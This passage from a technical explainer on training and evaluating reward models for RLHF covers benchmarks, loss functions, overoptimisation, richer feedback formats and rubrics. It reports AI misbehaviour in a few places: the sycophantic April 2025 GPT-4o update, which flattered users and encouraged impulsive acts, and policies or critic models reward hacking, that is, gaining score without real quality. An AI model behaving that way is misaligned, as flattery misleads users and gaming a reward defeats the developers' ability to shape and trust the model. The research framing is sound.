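As with the sum-to-zero penalty, a reward model can do better on Hard pairs without getting better at detecting subtle differences. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's older set of 80,000 pairs, then estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. They chose weights that they expected to make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, and retrained it with those weights.

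| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted pairs | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Accuracy on the Normal pairs fell slightly, so this reward model didn't get better at finding errors. The reweighting also targeted RM-Bench, so the gain on the Hard pairs is partly specific to that benchmark. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which wasn't used to choose the weights.

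### Writing, where nobody can check the answer

Benchmarks of this kind test whether a reward model can find a mistake, but some preferences don't involve mistakes, such as a teacher's wish to leave the pupil something to do or a reader's liking for a restrained ending.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts judged by human annotators, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres. The two texts in each pair are matched for correctness, factual accuracy and length, which removes cues that usually help identify the preferred text. Reward models that output a single score picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. General language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, while reward models that first write out their reasoning reached 81.8%.

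Readers' disagreements about stories can't fully explain the low scores. Disagreement limits every predictor equally, and one predictor gets 81.8% on the same labels, so the limit must be at least that high. The accuracy of some reward models also ranged from 18.2% to 81.8% depending on the genre. A model that had only failed to learn a genre's preferences should get about half its pairs right. At 18.2%, it has probably learned something that goes against what readers of that genre like, unless the genre has very few pairs.

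### Maths tutoring

The tutoring study by Petukhova and Kochmar is the most direct check on the preference for hints over solutions. Four annotators labelled 337 of the 414 test pairs. The researchers inferred the other 77, counting A as better than C if the annotators had chosen A over B and B over C.

The Skywork model with eight billion parameters, which scores 92.8% on RM-Bench, gets 64% on these pairs. The researchers' own reward model, with half a billion parameters, gets 68% after training on 2,979 pairs of tutors' replies, ranked by a weighted sum of ratings. Adding 833 synthetic pairs raised this to 74%, a statistically significant gain. The replies in each synthetic pair deliberately differ in one respect, because a language model had improved how one of them identifies and locates the pupil's mistake. The researchers tried many such additions, some of which lowered accuracy to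 67%. They chose the best result on the same test set, so 74% somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Adding the same pairs to the training data of a model three times as large raised its accuracy only from 69% to 70%.

By a rough estimate, a good part of the gap between the reward model's 74% accuracy and 100% is due to the model rather than to disagreements among the annotators. On the pairs that all four annotators judged, their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If they had only two options and used them equally often, this would mean they agreed on 86% of pairs. By the calculation used for InstructGPT's labellers, a perfect predictor could then reach between 86% and 92%. The estimate is rough because the annotators could also call two replies equally good or poor, and because a single annotator labelled some of the pairs.

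A reward model's score depends as much on the choice of test as on the model. On a different set of 181 pairs, each with one reply from an experienced teacher and one from a novice, the small model scores 83%. The novices often wrote things like "try again", which a reward model can mark down without understanding teaching.

### Personal preferences

When people's preferences differ, a reward model's average accuracy can hide how poorly it matches some of them. Suppose a teacher and a parent each judge the same 100 pairs and disagree about 40 of them. A reward model that isn't given the judge's identity can match both of them on 60 pairs but only one of them on each of the other 40, so its average accuracy can't exceed 80%. It can reach 80% by agreeing with the teacher on half of the disputed pairs or on all of them. In the first case it agrees with each person on 80 pairs, while in the second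 it agrees with the teacher on all 100 and with the parent on only 60.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences. It covers 24 configurations, including ordinary scalar reward models, language models that write judgements, and models trained with DPO. It reports pairwise accuracy, accuracy at picking the best of several replies, and how consistent the rankings are. The example of the teacher and the parent shows why developers also need to break down the results by person or group, whichever measure they use.

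### A racing game

Driving is easier to measure than teaching, so it is a useful test of how the cross-entropy loss handles correct labels. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward that makes an agent drive fast in the simulator Gran Turismo 7. They took 56 solo runs by the game's built-in drivers and labelled 1,429 pairs by lap time, marking the faster run as chosen. People didn't judge the pairs, so disagreement between them couldn't limit the result.

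The reward was a weighted sum of features, and training could change only the weight for progress along the track. A person had set this weight to 1.0 by default, and training with the cross-entropy loss lowered it to 0.5. Agents trained with the lower weight averaged 277.7 seconds for their fastest lap, compared with 276.0 seconds for agents trained with the default. They also failed to complete a lap with an average of 11 of the 552 cars, compared with 5 for the default. The paper reports these driving results but not pairwise accuracy.

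The weight stopped growing because the model ranked some pairs wrongly. Raising the weight made the predictions for these pairs worse, so their gradients pushed the weight down. Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on confident mistakes, so a minority of misranked pairs can cancel out the gradients from all the others.

Muslimani and colleagues' alternative, called Soft-TAC, uses

loss = 1 − tanh(α × d)

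where d is the chosen run's total reward minus the rejected run's, and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. With α at 1, the slope is −1 when the scores are equal and only about −0.001 when d is −4, where cross-entropy has a slope of −0.982. Badly misranked pairs hardly pull at all. Training with this loss gave a weight of 7.0, and the agents' average lap time fell to 270.7 seconds.

Training with cross-entropy finds the weight that makes the predicted probabilities fit the labels best, so a low weight on progress can accurately reflect how reliably progress predicts the faster lap. This becomes a problem when developers add the weighted progress term to other terms whose weights they set by hand, because the weight then has to express how much progress matters.

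A loss that stops correcting misranked pairs can also miss subtle objectives. In the tutor's data, a network that has learned to count words will confidently misrank exactly the 20 pairs that show what the teacher wants. Cross-entropy would keep correcting the network on those pairs, whereas Soft-TAC would treat them much like labelling errors. The evidence for Soft-TAC is also weaker with human labels. In the game Lunar Lander, with 148 pairs that one of the researchers judged, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, but across ten training runs this difference could well be due to chance.

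### From test scores to better policies

Lambert and Calandra call the wider problem objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict human choices, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and judge the result by other tests, but success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next.

How well a reward model's benchmark results predict its performance in practice depends on how developers use its scores. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, knowledge, coding and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores in the Focus and Ties domains correlated less with the quality of the picks, because none of the seven tests measured those skills. The tests would also fail to show whether a reward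 model had learned a subtle preference that they don't measure.

Results differed for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. A reward model built on a different language model from the policy often did much worse, even when its benchmark score was high. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself.

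Earlier studies also gave little evidence that benchmark scores predict policy performance. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy performance, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models and the result wasn't statistically significant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies.

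### What picking the best of 100 does

Optimisation can do more harm to a subtle objective than a test on random pairs suggests. Suppose a reply's quality and a surface cue are two independent quantities, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a normal curve. The reward model's score is

score = quality + 0.5 × cue

This is a very good reward model by ordinary standards. It scores the higher-quality of two random replies above the other 85% of the time.

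The score has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Each quantity's average rise is its covariance with the score, divided by the score's standard deviation and multiplied by 2.51. The covariance is 1 for quality and 0.5 for the cue, so quality rises by 2.24 and the cue by 1.12.

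The example can also include a subtle criterion that is unrelated to quality and has a correlation of −0.5 with the cue. For the tutor, the cue could be how thorough a reply looks, and the criterion could be how much it leaves for the pupil to do. The criterion's covariance with the score is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, so the criterion falls by 0.56.

| Replies to choose from | Quality | Cue | Subtle criterion |
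|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.92 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| 16 | +1.58 | +0.79 | −0.39 |
| 100 | +2.24 | +1.12 | −0.56 |
| 1,000 | +2.90 | +1.45 | −0.72 |

When the reward model picks one reply out of 100, about 72% of its picks are worse than the average reply on the subtle criterion. On random pairs, it gives the higher score to the reply that is better on this criterion 43% of the time, which a developer could easily mistake for chance. The average user still sees a large improvement in quality, so satisfaction scores may well go up.

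Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty has the same effect. If the quantities are normally distributed, the best policy shifts each quantity's mean by its covariance with the score, divided by the penalty weight β. At a β of 0.446, quality rises by 2.24 and the subtle criterion falls by 0.56, as before. A weaker penalty makes both changes larger but leaves their ratio the same, so the developer has to change the score to change the ratio.

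### When quality itself falls

In this example, quality never stops rising because both quantities are normally distributed and extreme values of the cue are rare. A few badly misjudged replies change that. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is padded nonsense with a real quality of 0, the same as an average reply, but the reward model overrates it so much that it always wins.

With 10 replies to choose from, one of these turns up about 1% of the time, and the average quality of the picks is 1.36. With 100, it turns up 10% of the time, and average quality rises to 2.03. With 1,000, it turns up 63% of the time, and average quality drops to 1.07, even though the average score is the highest of the three. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means that the score keeps rising after the quality it was meant to measure has stopped rising or begun to fall.

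Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge quality would have been too expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for their outputs.

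Their measure of how far optimisation had gone was d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the new distribution of replies differs from the original one. For the best of n replies, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and d is 1.9. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best of n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

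Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it (this β is not the penalty weight). For the best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at a d of 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 replies, and the gain falls back to zero by a d of 5.

With larger reward models and more comparisons, the gold score peaked further from the original policy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. That figure applies to a whole dataset with one gold standard, but many subtle criteria determine the preference in fewer than 2,000 pairs. Penalizing distance from the original policy didn't improve the best gold score reached at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

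Lambert and Calandra list three partial remedies for this problem: combining several reward models, averaging the weights of several networks, and limiting how far the score may rise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that models trained with DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explained that if extreme overrating is common enough, a policy can reach an enormous score while staying close to the original model and gaining no real quality. The open reward models they examined did not seem to have errors of this kind.

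The gold standard in Gao's experiments was a single score. Any quality it didn't reward could have declined from the first step without appearing in the curves, as the subtle criterion does in the table above. A developer who stops when measured quality peaks may therefore have stopped too late to preserve qualities that weren't measured.

### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

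Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose the tutor gives a hint 20% of the time and a full solution 80% of the time, and almost never writes gibberish. The true order, from best to worst, is hint, solution, gibberish. Two reward models use the same range from 0 to 1.

| | Hint | Solution | Gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly |
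|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 of 3 |

Model 1 is perfectly accurate, but nearly the whole range of its scores reflects a distinction the policy never needs to make. When a policy chooses between two replies, the push towards the better one is p(1 − p) times the gap in scores, where p is the policy's current probability of choosing the better reply. The push is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0016 under model 1 and 0.16 under model 2, so the policy learns to give hints a hundred times as fast under model 2, even though that model is less accurate. Training for longer doesn't help much, because with a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy gives hints 22% of the time under model 1 and more than 99% of the time under model 2.

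Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. If a reward model's scores for the policy's replies vary little, reinforcement learning improves the policy slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The variance depends on which replies the policy tends to write, so the same reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for another. In their experiments, with language models of up to eight billion parameters, less accurate reward models whose scores varied more sometimes raised the true reward faster. Malik and colleagues cite this result alongside their own finding that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

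When an objective is subtle, the reward model may rank pairs correctly but by a margin too small to matter in training. If labellers choose the hint 55% of the time, the fitted gap between the two scores is only 0.20. A test counts that pair as a full success, but in training any cue that adds 0.5 to a reply's score outweighs the gap. Some newer algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), divide the scores by their spread within a group of replies to the same prompt. This would remove most of model 1's disadvantage in speed when the group contains only hints and solutions, but it would also magnify any noise the reward model adds to such small gaps.

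### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll it back three days later and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

According to that account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. The update also changed how memory and fresher data were used. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.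 The company didn't claim to have isolated the effect of any one change.

Such a change could make optimisation favour agreement instead of discouraging it. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of extra agreement lowers the primary signal by 0.3 and raises the thumbs signal by 0.5. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5 in the sum, the extra agreement lowers the total reward by 0.05. At a weight of 0.7, it raises the total by 0.05.

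In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward, which loss it used, or how it weighted the signals. Each of these ratings also applies to a single reply rather than a comparison of two. The published facts therefore don't establish that the Bradley-Terry model or the cross-entropy loss failed. They fit better with a fault in the labels and in how the signals were combined: users liked agreement, and adding the scores together let that preference outweigh a check on it.

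OpenAI's tests before the release failed to reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements looked good.

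## Richer feedback and other kinds of reward model

A preference pair can't record a remark like the one from OpenAI's expert testers that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. Developers can also ask labellers how much better the chosen reply is, how good each reply is by itself, or what made the difference. Training on these answers requires different losses, and sometimes a different kind of reward model.

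### How much better

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators say which reply in each pair was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look closely at small differences.

Let d be the score difference (chosen minus rejected), and let m be 1, 2 or 3 for the three grades. Developers have put such grades into the cross-entropy loss in three ways:

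margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(d)

soft-label loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Meta used the margin loss for Llama 2. This loss subtracts a margin m from the score difference, so training pushes the scores apart for longer. HelpSteer2-Preference introduced the scaled loss, which counts a "much better" pair three times. The soft-label loss turns each grade into a target probability p, for example 0.95 for the strongest of four grades and 0.65 for the weakest. The table shows the slope of each loss when the current score difference is 0.8.

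| Loss | Weakest grade | Strongest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.310 | −0.310 |
| Margin (m = 1 or 3) | −0.550 | −0.900 |
| Scaled (m = 1 or 3) | −0.310 | −0.930 |
| Soft label (p = 0.65 or 0.95) | +0.040 | −0.260 |

The positive slope means that training moves the two scores closer together, because a difference of 0.8 is already too large for a weak preference.

The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 6,766 pairs with different losses. The plain and margin losses both reached 91.5% on RewardBench, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. Sampling error on each figure is about half a point, so the gain is small but plausible. The gain didn't carry over to direct preference optimisation, where the three versions produced policies that differed by less than the error of the tests.

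Grades can still change which reply scores higher. In the admissions example, ninety customers mildly prefer the reply that leaves out the Pell Grant, and ten strongly prefer the reply that explains it. Suppose the ninety always answer "slightly better" and the ten always answer "much better". Under the scaled loss, the ninety customers' choices have a total weight of about 56 and the ten customers' choices about 64. The reply that explains the grant therefore gets the higher score, which went to the other reply under the plain loss.

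However, the usual data cleaning can remove this advantage. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those grades were far apart, and another 22% where the average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878, partly because the team removed the disagreements. If a teacher had called the hint "much better" while two other annotators mildly preferred the solution, the team would have dropped the pair.

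### Ties and learned thresholds

Developers can let labellers record ties instead of forcing a choice and dropping the near-even pairs. A labeller who sees no difference but has to choose may pick at random. Many such labels average out to equal scores, and ties give the same result with less noise. Ties can still miss subtle preferences, because a hurried labeller will call the leading question and the worked solution equally good, and the network will learn to score them equally.

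*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) keeps the usual cross-entropy loss but treats each grade as a fraction between 0 and 1, with a tie counted as one half. Its "wisdom of the crowd" assumption is that these fractions average out to the true probability of the choice. This assumption fails if the annotators all overlook the same thing.

Statisticians have modelled ties as a separate outcome since the 1960s. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, extend the idea to grades by cutting the scale of score differences at thresholds that the network learns along with the scores. If the threshold for "slightly better" is t₁ and the one for "better" is t₂, then

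P(exactly "slightly better") = σ(d − t₁) − σ(d − t₂)

Suppose the thresholds for the three grades are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 for one reply, and −0.5, −1.5 and −3 for the other. For a score difference of 0.8, the model gives "much better" a probability of 10%, "better" 23%, "slightly better" 24% and a tie 21%. The remaining 21% goes to grades favouring the other reply. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the recorded grade. A penalty keeps the thresholds small, because otherwise the network could keep lowering the loss on well-fitted data by scaling up all scores and thresholds together.

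This replaces hand-picked margins with numbers learned from the data, but the gain is uneven. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of seven or eight billion parameters on each of two graded datasets and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their best version beat the margin, scaled and soft-label losses in 7 of the 12 overall results. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong reply has the more appealing style, it scored below 50% in all six settings. A grade doesn't show which feature of the reply it was given for, so a network can learn to associate "much better" with length as easily as with content.

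In one comparison, the new model made 282 errors on RewardBench, while a model trained with the plain loss made 433. The average score gap on those errors was also smaller, at 0.50 instead of 3.83. Some of that reduction may be a change of scale, since the penalty on the thresholds also tends to keep the scores small. On new pairs, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time, so it had learned something about how strong preferences are.

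### A rating for each reply

With ratings, annotators score each reply by itself, which gives the score a fixed meaning. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated every reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4 before they compared the pair. A regression reward model learns to predict this rating by minimising the squared error, so if it predicts 3.2 and the annotator gave 4, the loss is 0.64.

The resulting scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, and a developer can discard every reply below 3, whatever the prompt. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow this, because its scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ for each prompt. The best comparison-trained model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

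Because the team had ratings and comparisons for the same replies, they could compare the two kinds of training fairly. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0% on RewardBench, against 91.5% for the plain Bradley-Terry loss and 92.7% for the scaled one. The team concluded that the format matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the annotations. Training the regression model further on the comparisons with the scaled loss raised its score to 93.7%. Moving the weights further in the direction they had changed during this second stage raised it to 94.1%.

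The combination probably helps because a five-point scale is coarse. When both replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A teacher could rate the leading question and the worked solution 3 each, since both are correct and polite, but still choose the question every time. A network trained only on the ratings could not learn this preference, because the ratings don't record it.

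*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to train a reward model to judge absolute quality, mostly from comparisons. The model gives each reply a probability for every possible rating. The probability that one reply is preferred to another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. If half the raters would give a hint the top mark and half the bottom one, the model can in principle represent both groups. Some training replies are also labeled good, normal or bad. Adding these labels changed the average over four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size, so their main benefit is a score that is easier to interpret.

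### Reasons in the labeller's own words

Grades and ratings still don't include the reason a reply was better. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) let people add a sentence to their choice between two clips of a robot moving among pedestrians. A language model matched the sentence to a list of features, such as speed and distance to people. The method then found the moments in the preferred clip where those features were highest or lowest, and added terms to the cross-entropy loss that raised or lowered the reward there. This gives the network information about which part of the clip mattered. But the researchers fixed the list in advance, so the method can't use a complaint about a feature that isn't on it.

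Training a model to imitate written reasons can also make it less accurate. The HelpSteer2 annotators explained their choices, and the NVIDIA team trained a model to write such an explanation before naming the better reply. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0%. The dataset was small and the explanations followed no set form, so explanations collected in a more structured way might work better.

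Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, who had found that reward models often choose correctly for bad reasons, use human critiques to check a reward model's reasoning instead of training it to imitate them. Their model reads the prompt and both replies, writes its own critique and then chooses. In reinforcement learning, it gets no reward for a wrong choice and a reward of 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if its critique makes largely the same main points as the human's. GPT-5 mini compares the two critiques and counts irrelevant points against the model as well as missing ones, because rewarding only the share of human points covered tended to produce reward hacking.

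Most preference data have no critiques, so the team trained a second network to predict the bonus for pairs without them and kept updating it as the reward model's writing changed. Without that network, giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than not using critiques.

On the same 164,000 pairs, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 61.6% over seven benchmarks without the bonus and 63.4% with it. The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match the average of its results. Training took 26% longer per step, not counting the work of producing the critiques. In comparisons judged by four language models, the policy trained with the critique-based reward model won 52% and lost 39%, with the rest tied.

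This baseline also writes critiques, so the comparison doesn't measure a gain over cross-entropy. Three older scalar reward models with eight billion parameters averaged between 65.7% and 68.7% on the same benchmarks, though they had different training data. The check also depends on GPT-5 mini recognising when two critiques make the same point. The team tested it on only 49 examples, and it was right in about 86%.

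### Letting people name what they are comparing

Sometimes a labeller can't say which of two attempts is better because each is better in a different way. In one task, a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it used its gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it used the spatula but dropped the toast.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators name the respects in which they were comparing two attempts and choose a winner for each. The reward model receives the name as text, and for an axis l such as "hygiene" it predicts

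P(attempt 1 over attempt 2 on l) = σ(r(attempt 1, l) − r(attempt 2, l))

The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the axes. Since the axis is an input, one network can learn that "speed" and "fast" mean nearly the same thing, which separate outputs for a fixed list of criteria can't do. The policy then learns to act according to a set of axes and a desired score on each.

For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. The labels also changed as the robots improved. As a robot learned to fold shorts, annotators first commented on whether it had made each fold, and later on wrinkles and alignment. People may therefore name a subtle criterion only after the obvious failures stop, which is a reason to collect feedback in several rounds.

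On four real tasks, the method did 38 percentage points better on average than the next best one, with 20 attempts per method. In one simulated experiment, the ordinary method and the new one got the same number of comparisons. On an object-sorting task, success was 0.84 with named axes and 0.79 with a single overall preference, a difference well within the error. On a task where the robot had to place a nut on a peg quickly, the gap was much larger, with 1.19 successful placements per unit of time against 0.73. The training data contained fast placements only on the other peg, and the policy combined the speed of those examples with the correct peg from others.

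Annotators needed about half as long per judgement, but with five judgements per pair, each pair took more time in total. Somebody also has to choose which axes the policy will use and what score to request on each, and they may leave out hygiene if only one annotator ever mentions it.

### Judgements written before the score

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a score or a choice. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning on ordinary preference pairs, rewarding choices that match the label. Writing out its reasoning lets it use more computation per judgement than a scalar head does. For example, it can work through the pupil's sum before deciding whether a hint is correct.

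Whether this helps depends on the test. DeepSeek built a generative reward model and a Bradley-Terry one, each with 27 billion parameters, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists their results. The generative model scored 5 points higher on RewardBench and 11 points higher on RMB, a benchmark that includes picking the best of several replies. The Bradley-Terry model scored 7 points higher on a test of correctness and led by 68.3% to 64.7% on a test built from real human preferences.

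Written reasoning had seemed most useful for creative writing, where *Beyond Correctness* reported a 29-point lead over scalar reward models. The Alibaba team tested several models on what appears to be the same set of pairs and found a much smaller difference. Reasoning reward models with 7 billion parameters scored 52% to 55%, those with 32 billion scored 62% to 64%, and the best scalar model, with 70 billion, scored 60%. The two studies may have used different prompts or model versions. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the 29-point lead looks like weak evidence that reasoning captures taste.

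Scoring a response with a scalar reward model takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a written assessment can take hundreds of tokens. The assessment may also mislead readers, because a model that misses the pupil's next step will still write a fluent comparison of everything else.

### Rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), a strong language model reads each prompt with a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A smaller model then checks the policy's replies against the list. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets:

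reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In a second version, the checking model reads the whole list of criteria and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall, though it is harder to see how it weighs the criteria.

Suppose a rubric for the tutor has three items: the reply contains no errors (1.0), it addresses the pupil's mistake (0.7) and it is friendly (0.3). The leading question and the worked solution meet all three, so both get a reward of 1. If we add "leaves at least one step for the pupil" as an essential criterion (1.0), the question still gets 1 but the solution drops to 2/3. Without that criterion, training on the rubric won't teach the policy to prefer hints. Comparisons would at least contain the preference,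 even if nobody had put it into words.

The experiments show that results depend heavily on what goes into the list. Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on health questions and tested it on 1,000 other questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
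| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Much of the gain from using a rubric instead of a simple mark comes from the reference answer, since a rubric written without a reference answer does hardly better than a simple mark given with one. In a separate experiment, a generic rubric used for all prompts, with items such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each question required.

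HealthBench scores replies with rubrics, so it favors a policy trained on them. The study also includes no reward model trained on comparisons with cross-entropy loss, so it doesn't show whether rubrics would do better than such a model on the same questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that combines rubrics with checkable answers and gets better results than with either alone.

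Developers can reduce the risk of a missing criterion by training the rubric writer on human choices, as some of the 2026 systems do. This training rewards criteria that explain those choices. The rubric can still include a surface cue such as "uses numbered steps", but a person can read that criterion and delete it. A cue is much harder to find and remove when a network encodes it as a direction.

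### Keeping the loss and improving the pairs

The strongest evidence for keeping the loss unchanged comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained models of at most eight billion parameters with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and put a great deal of work into the data. When they compared reward models built on one 27-billion-parameter language model, the original had the best average score, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

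The method starts with a language model writing notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a user would want, and how to judge that pair. People check these notes and label the pair, using search engines to check facts and running code to see whether it works. The team then trains a reward model and looks for pairs that the model ranks wrongly or with low confidence.

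For each of those pairs, the method fetches up to eight similar ones from a large unverified pool. It fetches all eight if the reward model misranked the pair, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the right choice. For example, it fetches three when p is 0.69. Several language models label the new pairs after reading similar examples that people have labelled. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. They then filtered tens of millions more automatically, keeping pairs that the reward model agreed with and having the language models judge the rest.

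Adding 12 million pairs without this treatment brought no improvement, but training on 290,000 treated pairs was enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The finished eight-billion-parameter model scored 77.3% on one test of real human preferences, compared with 66.3% for a generative reward model with 70 billion parameters.

In the experiment most directly relevant to subtle objectives, the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. The team added each set to the same starting data.

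| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two replies | +0.4 |
| The notes on what to look for as well | +1.1 |
| The notes, search engines and other tools | +3.2 |

The sets could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so only the largest gain clearly exceeds that. That gain fits Xing's argument for paying for fewer but better-informed labels. Labels from language models alone added only 0.1 points.

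Comparison data can be improved by changing which responses are paired, even without better labels. On two further datasets, Sun and colleagues again found that comparing responses to different prompts worked better than comparing responses to the same prompt, though the labels still came from a reward model instead of people.

Curation can also lose a subtle preference, because the automatic stage removes pairs that conflict with the current reward model and the language models. The team reversed the labels on discarded pairs and got a further improvement on benchmarks. Most of those labels were presumably mistakes. But if the reward model and the language models both score thorough answers higher, a teacher's correct choice of a hint will look like a mistake too, and reversing that label trains the reward model to prefer the opposite of what the teacher wanted.

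The benchmarks wouldn't reveal this, because they mostly test preferences that the curators share. This heavily curated model did worse on Petukhova and Kochmar's tutoring pairs than a network one sixteenth its size trained on tutors' replies. Liu and colleagues also cite a concurrent study in which more data helped models learn objective preferences but not subjective ones.

### What the teacher's preference becomes

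Suppose the teacher compares the leading question with the worked solution again, and prefers the question because it leaves the pupil something to do.

| Kind of feedback | What the teacher records | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | The question | The reason and its importance |
| Graded choice | The question is "much better" | The reason |
| Ratings | 4 for the question, 3 for the solution | The reason, and the preference too if both get a 3 |
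| Written critique | "The solution does all the pupil's work" | How far this applies to other replies |
| Named axes | The question wins on "work left for the pupil", the solution on "completeness" | How to weigh the two |
| Rubric | "Leaves at least one step for the pupil", essential | Exceptions that nobody wrote down |
| Carefully checked choice | The question, with fewer slips | The reason |

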